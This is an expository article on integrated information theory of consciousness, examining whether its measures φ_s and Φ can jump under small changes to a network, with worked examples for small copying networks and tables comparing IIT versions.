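# Discontinuity in integrated-information measures of consciousness

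## What integrated information measures, and what a jump would be

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004. Tononi and his colleagues start from experience, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts from the brain or behaviour and looks for what produces experience. They list the features they think every experience must have, then work out what a physical system must be like to have those features too. They conclude that consciousness is a system's irreducible cause-effect power upon itself, meaning its capacity, as one whole, to constrain its own past and future states. In the theory, a number called Φ (the Greek capital phi) measures how much consciousness a system has in its current state.

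The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* contrasts a digital camera with a brain. The camera's sensor takes in a great deal of information about a scene, but none of its photodiodes affects any other, so the sensor as a whole has a Φ of zero. The picture informs whoever looks at it but makes no difference to the camera. Neurons affect one another in loops, which is why, on this theory, a brain can be conscious and a camera can't.

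Tononi's group has revised the mathematics several times. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. It rests on six axioms about experience:

- Existence: there is an experience.
- Intrinsicality: the experience exists for itself, not for an onlooker.
- Information: it is specific, this experience and not some other.
- Integration: it is one whole, irreducible to separate experiences.
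- Exclusion: it is definite, with these contents, neither more nor fewer.
- Composition: it has a structure of distinctions and of relations that bind them.

Each axiom has a matching postulate, a requirement on the physical system. Exclusion matters most for jumps. Under its postulate, when several overlapping sets of units might each qualify as conscious, only one of them is. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) defend much of the theory in *Integrated information theory*, but they describe exclusion as arguably the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious.

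### Cutting a two-unit system

The calculation starts with a set of units, each in one of a few states (say ON or OFF), all updating together in discrete steps. Their behavior is described by a transition probability matrix, which has a row for each state the system could be in now, a column for each state it could be in next, and in each cell the probability of going from the row's state to the column's. These probabilities have to come from intervention, meaning that an experimenter sets the system into every possible state in turn, including states it would never reach by itself, and records what follows.

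About the smallest interesting case is a system of two units, A and B, in which each unit copies the state the other had one step ago. If both are ON they stay ON, if both are OFF they stay OFF, and if they differ they swap. In this example, both are ON now.

Albantakis and colleagues use "intrinsic information" to measure how much the present state determines the next one. They multiply the probability of a next state by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the present state raises that probability above chance, and they take the next state with the largest product. By chance, each of the four next states has a probability of 1/4. Given that both units are ON, the probability of ON-ON is 1, so the intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 "ibits", the theory's unit. The same calculation run backwards gives 2 ibits for the past.

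Integration asks for more than this, because the two units might be doing it separately. The test is to cut the system and see what it loses. To cut a connection is to feed random noise to the unit at its receiving end. If θ stands for one way of cutting, the loss on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e(\theta)=p(s'\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p^{\theta}(s'\mid s)}$$

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state found in the previous step, and p^θ is the probability of s′ when noise runs through the severed connections. A similar expression gives the loss on the cause side, and the smaller of the two losses is the one used. A cut is directional and may sever a part's outputs, its inputs, or both.

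The pair can be cut in three ways. Cutting the connection from B to A makes A's next state random, with ON and OFF equally likely, so the probability of ON-ON drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting the connection from A to B causes the same loss. Cutting both lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits.

System integrated information, φ_s, is the loss across the system's weakest link, the minimum partition. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2019) explain in *Measuring Integrated Information* that using raw losses to find this partition would bias the search towards lopsided cuts, since a small part has little information to share. IIT 4.0 corrects for this by dividing each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. The cut with the lowest ratio is the minimum partition, and φ_s is the undivided loss across it. For the copying pair, the ratios are 1/1, 1/1 and 2/2, so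 all three cuts tie. Albantakis and colleagues break ties by taking the cut with the largest undivided loss, so φ_s is 2 ibits.

If the connection from B to A is permanently removed and the one from A to B is kept, A wanders at random and B follows it. This system still has plenty of causation, but its φ_s is zero, because cutting only what B sends to A changes nothing. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) defends this result on the grounds that a part that receives from the rest and gives nothing back has no role in specifying what the rest will do, so the system does not specify its next state as a whole. In a network of any size, φ_s is zero unless every unit can reach every other by following the arrows. A purely feed-forward network therefore has a φ_s of zero, however elaborate it is.

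### From φ_s to Φ

A positive φ_s is not enough to make a system conscious. In a large network, many overlapping sets of units have a positive φ_s, and under the exclusion postulate only a set whose φ_s exceeds that of every set overlapping it can be conscious. Such a set is called a *complex*. To find the complexes, one identifies the set with the highest φ_s, removes its units from the search, and repeats the search on the remaining units until the network is divided into complexes that share no units.

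Marshall and colleagues analyze a network of eight units. Five of them, A to E, form a ring with strong connections running one way round it. F has a strong connection to itself, and G and H are a noisy pair with strong connections to each other. The network divides into F alone, with a φ_s of 0.49, then the ring with 0.12, then the pair with 0.06. A complex can therefore have a low φ_s, as long as competing sets of units have lower ones. Starting from A and adding the ring's units one at a time, Marshall and colleagues found that φ_s stayed low up to four units and rose substantially only when the fifth closed the loop. Before that, some cut could always avoid the strong connections.

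In principle the search also has to cover every *grain*, meaning every size of unit, length of time step and way of defining states. Neurons and milliseconds are one choice among very many. Even for a single grain, *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) puts the search for the minimum partition at the order of n factorial for n units, which is about 3.6 million for ten units and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty. All the exact values in the literature are for toy networks, and Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed these quantities for any real physical system.

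Φ is calculated only after the comparison has identified a complex. For each subset of the complex's units, one looks for the set of units over which its cause is most irreducible, and does the same for its effect. These sets are the subset's *purviews*, and a subset with both an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect is a *distinction*. A *relation* exists where the purviews of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. In the copying pair, A is one distinction (its cause and its effect both lie in B) and B is the other. Each distinction has 1 ibit of integrated information, as does the relation between its own cause and effect, so Φ = 4 ibits.

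φ_s and Φ can come apart badly. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units. One is a ring in which each unit drives the next, and it has a φ_s of 1.74 but only a handful of distinctions and relations. The other, a lattice of more specialised units, has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452. So φ_s settles *whether* a set of units is conscious, and Φ settles *how much*. This division of labour is fairly new. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper behind IIT 3.0, defined Φ as the difference that a cut makes to the system's whole cause-effect structure. A Φ from 2018 and a Φ from 2024 are therefore different quantities, and one can't read results about the first straight across to the second.

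### The objection

In *The Phi Value of Integrated Information Theory Might Not Be Stable*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2018) argues against Φ roughly as follows. The richness of a person's alert experience seems to stay about the same as neurons die and connections come and go. If Φ is the quantity of that experience, it should stay about the same too. A Φ that would drop sharply when a few connections disappear is measuring something else.

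Schwitzgebel altered small networks one feature at a time and found that Φ fell, but he offered the argument as a worry, not a refutation. Several people told him that Φ would be more stable in larger networks. He agreed that it might, and asked for a rigorous demonstration. The work of Barrett and colleagues suggests a different reply. They accept that IIT makes Φ the quantity of consciousness at a moment, but they think that describing a person's overall condition takes several numbers, including the average of Φ over time and the variability of what the person experiences. That would make a momentary dip in Φ less troubling. It would help less with a lasting drop after the loss of some neurons, since the average would fall too.

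The word "crash" covers two different things, and the rest of the dispute depends on keeping them apart. A measure is *continuous* at a given system if one can make its response as small as one likes by making the change to the system small enough. With T for the system's transition matrix and T′ for a slightly different one,

$$\lim_{T'\to T}\Phi(T')=\Phi(T)$$

A *discontinuity* is a point where a gap in the measure remains however small the change to the system. *Steepness* is a large response that shrinks as the change shrinks. Suppose a measure drops from 4 to 1 when the reliability of one connection falls from 0.9000 to 0.8999. The drop is steep, but it is continuous if the measure passes through every value in between. One cannot distinguish a discontinuity from steepness by comparing a single reading before the change with one after, so one has to examine what happens in between.

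The copying pair illustrates this if B always copies A, while A copies B with probability q and otherwise takes the opposite state. At q = 1, the connection from B to A is intact. At q = 1/2, A's state is random regardless of B's, so the connection is gone. The table below gives values for q from 1 to 1/2, calculated by hand from the published formulas with both units ON. The last column follows Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026). Their paper, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, adds a requirement that a system must leave itself some alternatives, which gives a perfectly deterministic system a φ_s of zero.

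| Reliability q of the copy from B to A | φ_s (2023) | Φ (2023) | φ_s (2026 revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 3.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the bottom of the table, where the connection is gone, the pair's φ_s and Φ are zero. They fall to zero gradually as q approaches 1/2, without a jump.

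Below q = 1, the 2023 value of φ_s is q log₂(2q), which approaches 1 as the copy approaches perfection. At q = 1 it is 2. This is a true discontinuity, though a rather technical one, and the tie rule produces it. The slightest noise in one connection breaks the three-way tie, so the lower-valued one-way cut becomes the minimum partition and φ_s immediately falls by half. Φ has no such jump, because it equals 4q log₂(2q) up to and including q = 1, where it reaches 4. A jump in φ_s therefore need not be a jump in the quantity of consciousness. The 2026 revision removes the jump at q = 1, because φ_s is now zero both there and in the limit. But there is still a tie when the two copies are equally unreliable, for example at 0.7 each. If the 2023 tie rule still applies, φ_s still halves when one of them gets very slightly worse.

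Schwitzgebel's argument requires that Φ change *little* under changes that leave experience alone, which is not quite the same as requiring continuity. A jump of a thousandth of an ibit would be harmless, while a continuous measure would still fail the requirement if losing one synapse in a billion cut its value by 90%. A large jump is the worst kind of failure, because even an arbitrarily small change to the system can cause it.

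### Four small changes

People who ask whether Φ is stable under small changes tend to mean different kinds of change, and an answer for one kind doesn't carry over to the others.

The fading copy in the table is a change in the strength of a connection. The definition of continuity suits this kind of change because the entries in the transition matrix are probabilities, which can change by any amount. Current IIT papers routinely make such changes, using connection weights and a noise parameter. Mayner and colleagues, for instance, vary the noise in a network of six units. When their determinism parameter is above about 0.775, all six units form a single complex. Below that value, the network splits into complexes of two units each.

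Schwitzgebel tried removing a whole connection, which is not an arbitrarily small change. An anonymous reader of his post pointed out that in a network with ten connections, losing one may be a significant change. No smaller deletion is possible, so no sequence of deletions converges to the original network, and deletions alone cannot test continuity. In the copying pair, deleting one connection alters every row of the transition matrix, turning a certainty into an even chance in each. The reader wanted connections with adjustable weights, so that one could change a weight by 0.00001 and see whether Φ changed by much more than that, but feared that IIT did not allow them. IIT 4.0 does. One can then weaken a connection continuously until it is gone, and ask separately how far Φ falls along the way and whether it ever jumps. Whether the loss of one connection matters less and less as networks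 grow is another question, perhaps the most important one for brains, but its answer does not determine whether a measure is continuous.

Φ also depends on the system's state. The same network with one more unit ON can have a quite different Φ, although the copying pair has the same Φ in all four of its states. A binary unit can't go halfway from OFF to ON, so here too there is no arbitrarily small step. One could give each unit many finely spaced states, but Barrett and colleagues warn that it is uncertain whether the theory's quantities would stay bounded as the number of states grew. It is also less clear that a swing in Φ would be a problem for the theory here, since experience does change from moment to moment as neurons fire and fall silent. A swing in the *amount* of experience would need explaining, though, if the person noticed no such change.

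The strangest of the four is a change outside the system. Outside units count as background conditions, and their current state helps determine the system's transition matrix. Suppose A turns ON when either B or some outside unit C was ON. A copies B as before while C is OFF, but when C is ON, A is ON whatever B does, which breaks the loop and makes φ_s for the pair zero. An outside change can also act through the competition between overlapping sets. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair of units has a φ_s of 0.17 and is a complex, while the same pair with a third unit added reaches only 0.13. If the larger set's φ_s rose above 0.17 and the pair's stayed the same, the pair would stop being a complex and would have no consciousness of its own. Schwitzgebel thinks this can happen to a system with any value of Φ, with nothing altered inside it and very little altered outside.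 He argues from the exclusion postulate, not from experiments on five-node networks, so the reply that larger networks are steadier does not answer his argument.

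## Where the definition permits jumps

IIT 4.0 calculates Φ by taking a series of maxima and minima, each over a finite list of past states, next states, cuts, purviews, sets of units or grains. If every number on a list varies continuously with the system, so do the largest and the smallest. But some steps use one number to select an item, then continue the calculation with a different number belonging to that item. The result can jump when the selection changes, because two items can tie on the first number and differ widely on the second.

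Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, says that integrated information can change discontinuously when the wiring changes slightly, and gives this as one reason proofs about it are hard. The formulas in Albantakis et al. (2023) show which steps cause these jumps.

### Steps that only produce kinks

The calculation starts with what the present state s makes likely. The intrinsic information about each possible next state s̄ is

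$$ii_e(s,\bar s)=p_e(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar s\mid s)}{p_e(\bar s)}$$

Here p_e(s̄), the chance level, is the probability of s̄ averaged over every state the system could be in now. The expression stays continuous even where a probability reaches zero, the only place it could jump. The average includes the probability given the present state, so the fraction can never exceed the number of states. As the probability approaches zero, the factor in front of the logarithm takes the whole expression to zero.

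The loss caused by a cut θ has the same form. The published version adds one detail to the formula given earlier, and combines effects with causes:

$$\varphi_e(\theta)=p_e(s'_e\mid s)\left|\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}\right|_{+},\qquad \varphi_s(\theta)=\min\{\varphi_c(\theta),\,\varphi_e(\theta)\}$$

The bars with a plus sign replace any negative value with zero, so a cut that makes the selected next state *more* likely counts as a loss of zero. This puts a corner in the graph of the loss but does not make it jump.

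Taking the smallest of several losses also introduces no jumps. If f₁, …, fₙ are continuous, and the change to the system is small enough that none of them changes by more than ε, then their minimum also changes by at most ε.

- The function that was smallest before has risen by at most ε, so the minimum has risen by at most ε.
- No function has fallen by more than ε, so the minimum has fallen by at most ε.

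The same proof works for maxima with the signs reversed. If two cuts produce losses of 1 + t and 1 − t, for example, the smaller loss is 1 − |t|, which has a corner at t = 0 but no jump. If φ_s were simply the smallest loss over all cuts, minimizing over cuts would produce kinks but no jumps.

### Choosing a cut by one number and reporting another

In IIT 4.0, however, φ_s is the undivided loss across the minimum partition θ′, the cut with the lowest *ratio* of loss to size:

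$$\theta'=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\frac{\varphi_s(\theta)}{N(\theta)},\qquad N(\theta)=\sum_i |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|$$

S⁽ⁱ⁾ is one part of the cut system, and X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of units that the cut stops from sending output to that part. N(θ) therefore counts the connections that the cut could sever.

In an example with made-up numbers, cut A removes 1 ibit and has N = 2, a ratio of 1/2. Cut B removes 3(1 + e) ibits and has N = 6, a ratio of (1 + e)/2. When e is slightly below zero, B has the lower ratio and φ_s is just under 3. When e is slightly above zero, A has the lower ratio and φ_s is 1. The gap stays near 2 ibits however close e is to zero. The direction of the jump is also odd, because raising e increases the loss from cut B, yet φ_s drops by two thirds. At e = 0 exactly, the tie rule picks the larger value, 3, but this doesn't remove the jump.

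A small network behaves in the same way, as one can work out by hand. Three units form a ring in which B copies A, C copies B, and A copies C. All are ON. The first two copies are perfect, and A's copy of C has reliability q. Two kinds of cut matter:

- Severing everything that A receives costs q log₂(2q), with N = 2.
- Severing the weak link, one perfect link and the three connections that the ring could have but lacks costs q(1 + log₂(2q)), with N = 5.

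The two ratios are equal when log₂(2q) = 2/3, or q ≈ 0.794. Just above that reliability, φ_s is 1.32, and just below it, 0.53. Neither the tie rule nor any symmetry of the network contributes to this jump.

Φ does not jump at that point, because the ring is still the only set with a positive φ_s, and Φ adds up the ring's distinctions and relations without reference to the system's minimum partition. The jump in φ_s would matter if the ring belonged to a larger network in which an overlapping set had a φ_s of, say, 1, because the jump would then make that set, rather than the ring, the one with the highest φ_s.

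Whether the measure can jump depends on the version of the theory. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) formalises the IIT 2.0 measure, which uses normalised values to find the minimum partition but then takes the unnormalised value at that partition, so it can jump just as φ_s does. The divisor in 2.0 was the smallest entropy among the parts. IIT 3.0 dropped it, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), which calls whether and how to normalise an open question. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020) writes the 3.0 rule as a plain minimum of distances between the structures of the intact and cut systems, which adds no jumps of its own. IIT 4.0 brought normalisation back, both for cuts of the whole system and for the cuts that test each distinction. Some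 of the related measures in *Measuring Integrated Information* avoid the search by always cutting the system into single units.

Normalisation makes the minimum partition of two large clusters joined by a few units go through that bridge, as Marshall and colleagues intend. Reporting the ratio itself would keep this advantage and remove the jump, because the lowest ratio is a minimum of finitely many continuous functions and so is continuous. But Marshall and colleagues want φ_s to be an absolute amount. They prove that N(θ) is the largest loss possible for any system across the cut θ, so the ratio can't exceed 1. The copying pair already scores 1, so no brain could score higher than that pair.

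### When the selected effect changes

Before any cutting, the calculation has to select the system's effect, the next state with the most intrinsic information:

$$s'_e=\underset{\bar s}{\arg\max}\;ii_e(s,\bar s)$$

The amount of information in the winning state is a maximum, so it varies continuously. But the losses depend on which state wins, so they can change abruptly when the winner changes.

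The copying pair shows how much this matters if its connection fails in a different way. A copies B perfectly, but A's ON signal reaches B only with probability x. If the signal fails or A was OFF, B is OFF. Both units are ON now. When x = 1, this is the perfect copying pair.

Two next states are possible. Both units are ON with probability x, against a chance level of x/4. A is ON and B is OFF with probability 1 − x, against a chance level of (2 − x)/4. The intrinsic information about the two states is therefore

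$$2x\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-x)\log_2\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}$$

These are equal at x ≈ 0.273. Above that value, the selected effect is ON-ON. Severing either connection halves the probability of ON-ON, the three cuts tie, and φ_s is 2x. Below that value, the selected effect has B OFF. Severing A's signal to B now makes the selected state more likely, because B is OFF with probability 1 − x/2 instead of 1 − x. The cut counts as making no difference, so φ_s is zero and the pair is no longer a complex. Neither unit affects itself, so no smaller complex takes its place.

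The values in this table come from hand calculation with the 2023 formulas:

| Chance x that A's signal gets through | Selected next state | φ_s | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both ON | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | both ON | 1 | 3 |
| 0.28 | both ON | 0.56 | 2.56 |
| 0.27 | A ON, B OFF | 0 | 0 |

As x falls, Φ declines along the line 2 + 2x until it reaches about 2.55, then jumps to zero. The theory's quantity of consciousness is therefore discontinuous in this two-unit network. When random errors weakened the same connection in the earlier example, Φ fell to zero gradually, so whether Φ jumps can depend on how the connection weakens.

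In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues discuss ties as arising in systems with built-in symmetries. If two effect states tie, the system specifies the one that gives the larger φ_s or, if those are also equal, the one that gives the larger Φ. The tie at x ≈ 0.273 occurs because two curves cross as x varies, not because of symmetry, and one can expect such crossings in any network whose connections change strength. Albantakis and colleagues could reply that a system must specify one effect to have a specific experience, and that once B-OFF is the effect, A's signal no longer contributes to it. This explains why the theory has to select a single effect, but Φ still falls from 2.55 to zero.

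A change in the system's selected effect can also change Φ while φ_s stays positive. Each distinction is specified by a subset of the system's units and has its own integrated information, φ_d. It counts towards Φ only if the state of its cause purview agrees, unit by unit, with the system's selected cause, and the state of its effect purview with the selected effect. Suppose the selected effect changes from "C is ON" to "C is OFF". Every distinction whose effect includes C being ON then stops counting towards Φ, as do all its relations, however large its φ_d was just before the change.

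### Purviews and the multiplication of relations

Each distinction goes through the same procedure on a smaller scale. For every candidate purview, one selects the most informative state, finds the minimum partition by normalised loss and takes the undivided loss across it. Both sources of jumps therefore recur inside each distinction. The distinction's effect purview is then the one with the largest loss,

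$$z^*_e(m)=\underset{Z\subseteq S}{\arg\max}\;\varphi_e\big(m,z'_e(m,Z)\big)$$

and φ_d is the smaller of the winning values for cause and effect.

When two purviews are level, φ_d itself doesn't jump, because it reports the very number by which the purviews compete. The relations are another matter. A relation that binds a set **d** of distinctions has integrated information

$$\varphi_r(\mathbf d)=\min_{d\in\mathbf d}\;\frac{\text{number of units in the overlap}}{|z^*_c(d)\cup z^*_e(d)|}\;\varphi_d$$

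The formula depends on both the size and the position of the purviews. If a distinction's effect purview switches from unit B to unit C, the distinction's φ_d stays the same, but its effect purview no longer overlaps with the purviews of other distinctions that contain B.

A single switch of purview can remove many relations. Suppose 20 distinctions overlap on B, all with B in the same state. Every group of two or more of them forms a relation, which makes 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 relations over B. Each distinction belongs to 524,287 of these. If one distinction's purview switches from B to C, half of the relations over B therefore disappear, except for those whose members also overlap somewhere else. Mayeux notes that Φ can depend on which of several tied purviews one picks, and defines Φ as the largest value that any permitted choice gives. Albantakis and colleagues also resolve such ties in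 favour of the larger Φ. Neither rule affects the values on the two sides of a tie, where only one purview can be picked.

Some thresholds in the definition do not make Φ jump. For example, a distinction exists only if its φ_d is above zero, so the number of distinctions changes in whole steps as connections weaken. But a relation can never have more integrated information than its weakest distinction, so as a distinction's φ_d shrinks to zero, everything it contributes to Φ, including through relations, also shrinks to zero.

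### Competing in φ_s, credited with Φ

Exclusion causes the largest jumps. A set of units S in state s is a complex if it beats every set that overlaps it:

$$S\cap\tilde S\neq\varnothing\ \Rightarrow\ \varphi_s(s)>\varphi_s(\tilde s)\quad\text{for all }\tilde S\neq S$$

The winner's amount of consciousness is its Φ, which plays no part in this comparison. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which a pair of units competes with a six-unit set that contains it:

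| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| φ_s of the six-unit set | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| φ_s of the pair | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Φ of the six-unit set, if it wins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Φ of the pair, if it wins | 4 | 4 |
| Winner | six-unit set | pair |
| Φ of the winner | 10,000 | 4 |

A change of 0.01 in the pair's φ_s replaces the large complex, whose Φ is 10,000, with one whose Φ is 4. The remaining four units may form complexes of their own. The example uses 0.01 only for legibility. If the pair starts at 0.4999999, a change of less than a millionth has the same effect, so the jump in Φ is a discontinuity rather than a steep change. At an exact tie, the two sets exclude each other and the next best untied set becomes the complex, so Φ may be neither 10,000 nor 4.

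Published examples support the assumption that sets with nearly equal φ_s can have very different Φ. Albantakis and colleagues built three three-unit circuits that each count eight coins and then open a gate. Two of the circuits have the same φ_s, 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other a Φ of 3.64. They also slightly altered their six-unit lattice, which originally had a Φ of 11,452. In the altered network, the six units together have a φ_s of 0.15, but four of them have a φ_s of 0.27, so the six do not form a complex.

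Mayeux calls φ_s and Φ largely independent and proves results about both for a ring of units. Each unit switches ON if an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours are ON. If the ring has at least eight units and the number isn't a multiple of three, φ_s is above 4 for the whole ring and below 4 for every smaller set of units. With twenty units, all ON, Φ is at least 26 million. That Φ depends on a comparison between φ_s values on either side of 4. A small enough change can't reverse the comparison if those values vary continuously, but the gap between them gives no such guarantee where φ_s jumps.

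At the moment of a takeover, the two competing sets have the same φ_s, so the highest φ_s in the network does not jump. The amount of consciousness jumps only because IIT 4.0 measures it by a different quantity, Φ. In IIT 3.0, as Kleiner and Tull formalise it, the number that decides the competition is also the intensity of the winner's experience. A takeover could therefore change the place and character of the experience suddenly, but could not make its amount jump. Version 3.0 still permitted other jumps, because it measured the distance between a structure and its cut version, and that structure can change when a different purview becomes the best one for a subset. The use of two separate quantities is new in 4.0 and came with a broader notion of Φ. According to Albantakis and colleagues, Φ in 3.0 included only the distinctions that the minimum partition affected, whereas in 4.0 it includes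 all distinctions and their relations.

| Version | How one chooses the minimum partition | Sets compete in | The winner is credited with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | normalised loss | φ | φ |
| 3.0 | raw loss | Φ | Φ |
| 4.0 | normalised loss | φ_s | Φ |

The same gap opens at the bottom of the scale, where no rival is involved. A set needs a φ_s above zero to be a complex, but *any* amount above zero will do, and nothing in the definition scales Φ down when φ_s is tiny. Consider a ring of six units, all ON, in which each copies the one before it. Five copies are perfect, and the sixth, from F to A, has reliability q. No smaller set contains a loop, so the ring has no competitor. Working through the formulas by hand gives

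$$\Phi=5+4q\log_2(2q)\qquad\text{for }q>\tfrac12$$

With q = 1, this is 9. As the weak connection fades, φ_s drops once from about 1.60 to 0.72, near q = 0.88, because the minimum partition changes as it did in the three-unit ring. From there φ_s goes smoothly to zero as q approaches pure noise at 1/2, while Φ goes to 5. Only the distinctions of A and F and their relations depend on the fading connection, and the other four units keep theirs in full. At q = 1/2, the ring is an open chain with a φ_s of zero, and Φ is zero. (As a check on the method, the same rules applied to the slightly noisy six-unit ring of Albantakis and colleagues give 7.65, the Φ they report.)

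This effect did not appear in the copying pair because both of the pair's distinctions depended on the fading connection. In most networks, the jump happens before the large set's φ_s reaches zero, when some smaller set with its own loop comes to have a higher φ_s. In these networks, the jump therefore does not depend on the last step, which one could object never happens because no physical connection is ever exactly useless.

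### The choice of grain

At a coarser grain, a "macro" unit is a group of small units with a rule that turns their joint state into a single state, such as "ON if at least two of these three neurons are firing". The grain that gives the system the highest φ_s is chosen, and the system is then assigned its Φ at that grain, just as with overlapping sets.

The difference in Φ can again be large. Six neurons described individually have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 subsets that might be distinctions, while the same neurons described as two macro units of three have only 3. If the coarse description even slightly overtakes the fine one, Φ changes from a sum over up to 63 distinctions and their relations to a sum over at most 3 distinctions and their relations.

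Coarse descriptions also face a second comparison that sets of small units don't. A group qualifies as a macro unit only if its own φ_s, measured as a system, is higher than that of any system made from part of it. If it only ties with one of them, the group doesn't qualify, and any coarse description that uses it as a unit is excluded, even if that description's φ_s had been well above its rivals'. The highest φ_s in the network can then jump, because the list of candidates has changed and a maximum is only sure to be continuous over a fixed list.

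### Causes of a state that is almost impossible

The remaining source of jumps has nothing to do with ties. To find the cause of the present state s, one reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, treating all past states as equally likely beforehand:

$$p_c(\bar s\mid s)=\frac{p_c(s\mid\bar s)}{\sum_{\hat s}p_c(s\mid\hat s)}$$

The denominator adds up the probabilities with which past states lead to s. If no past state leads to s, this is zero divided by zero. Suppose that two past states lead to s, one with probability ae and the other with probability be, where e is small. The first past state then has an inferred probability of

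$$\frac{ae}{ae+be}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The e cancels. However close s is to being unreachable, the inferred cause depends only on the proportion between two tiny numbers.

For a concrete case, take two units that suppress each other. A is ON next if it is ON now and B is OFF, and B is ON next if it is ON now and A is OFF. If both are ON, both switch OFF. With perfect units, no state leads to both being ON. Now let each unit make a rare mistake. When only A is ON, B comes on by error with probability ae, and when only B is ON, A comes on by error with probability be. Suppose that both units are ON at the moment. A hand calculation gives, for a at least as large as b,

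$$\varphi_s=\frac{2a}{a+b}$$

φ_s is 2 if only B can make the mistake and 1 if both units are equally prone to it, whether the mistakes happen once in a thousand steps or once in a billion. As e goes to zero, φ_s can therefore approach any number from 1 to 2, depending on the ratio of a to b, so no value at e = 0 would make φ_s continuous there.

When e is above zero, φ_s is continuous but can be extremely steep. If each mistake has a one-in-a-billion probability, eliminating one mistake changes an entry of the transition matrix by a billionth and doubles φ_s.

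The main text of the 2023 paper has no separate rule for unreachable states, so the cause side is undefined for them. A defender can say that this matters little, because a system can be in an unreachable state only if someone put it there from outside or started it there. But this reply doesn't cover states that arise only by rare accident, where the formulas do apply and the measure does change steeply.

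Units outside a system can also leave its causes undefined. In the 2022 preprint, Albantakis and colleagues held outside units fixed in their present state when looking for causes. In the published version, they again use Bayes' rule, this time to infer the outside units' probable states one step earlier from the present state of the whole network. The denominator is now the total probability with which the whole network's past states lead to its present one. If no past state can lead to the present one, the denominator is zero, and the causes of even a small system inside the network are undefined. Albantakis and colleagues list how to treat outside units and how to resolve ties among the choices that remain open to revision.

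### How special the jump points are

Φ is continuous wherever the present state is reachable, every search in the calculation selects a single candidate without a tie, and the selected set has a positive φ_s. Under these conditions, a small enough change to the transition matrix leaves every selection the same. Φ is then a finite sum of continuous terms.

An exact tie requires the transition probabilities to satisfy an equation, so a network picked at random will almost never have one. Ties are common in symmetric networks and in perfectly reliable ones, which often appear in worked examples. If a network changes gradually, and one set of units has the highest integrated information at the start while a different, overlapping set has it at the end, the maximum must pass from one set to another at some point during the change. How often this happens depends on how many other sets have values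 close to the maximum, and a network of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets, even before counting different grains.

| Step in the 2023 definition | Kind of operation | Jump or kink | Where the derivation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic information about effects | continuous formula | neither | by hand |
| Setting negative losses to zero; taking the smaller of cause and effect | reports the maximum or minimum itself | kink | by hand |
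| Smallest raw loss over cuts (not used in 4.0) | reports the minimum itself | kink | by hand |
| Minimum partition by normalised loss | chooses by ratio, reports the undivided loss | jump in φ_s (1.32 to 0.53 in the three-unit ring) | by hand |
| Selecting the system's cause and effect | chooses by intrinsic information, reports losses | jump in φ_s and Φ (Φ from 2.55 to 0 in the pair) | by hand |
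| Dropping distinctions that disagree with the system's cause or effect | all-or-nothing filter | jump in Φ | by hand |
| Best purview of a distinction | chooses by loss; relations depend on the purview's position | kink in φ_d, jump in Φ | dependence on tied choices from Mayeux; count of relations by hand |
| A distinction's φ_d reaching zero | threshold on a vanishing term | no jump in Φ | by hand |
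| Exclusion among overlapping sets | chooses by φ_s, reports Φ | kink in the highest φ_s, jump in Φ | by hand, with invented numbers |
| A complex's φ_s reaching zero | threshold on φ_s, reports Φ | jump in Φ (5 to 0 in the six-unit ring) | by hand |
| Choice of grain | chooses by φ_s, reports Φ; macro units must qualify | jump in Φ, possibly in the highest φ_s | by hand |
| Causes of a nearly unreachable state | division by a vanishing probability | no single limit for φ_s, and steepness nearby | by hand |

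## Computations on small networks

The formulas show that Φ can jump, but not how much an ordinary change to a network alters it. Researchers have calculated exact values for some small networks, but mostly for purposes other than testing continuity, so the results need some interpretation.

### Changing one feature at a time

For *The Phi Value of Integrated Information Theory Might Not Be Stable*, Schwitzgebel used the calculator on the IIT website, which followed IIT 3.0 at the time and becomes too slow above six nodes. He took two ready-made five-node networks and made one change at a time to each, always starting from the original. In the first network, all nodes start ON, and a node comes ON if most of its inputs are ON. The second network's nodes all start OFF and follow Rule 90, a cellular automaton rule under which a node comes ON if exactly one of its two neighbours is ON.

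| Single change | Majority network (Φ = 10.7 at first) | Rule 90 network (Φ = 15.2 at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one node to the opposite state | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Delete one node | 1 | not reported |
| Delete one connection | 2.6 to 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Make a two-way connection one-way | 2.6 to 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Change the logic of one node | 0.4 to 13.0 | 1.8 to 19.2 |

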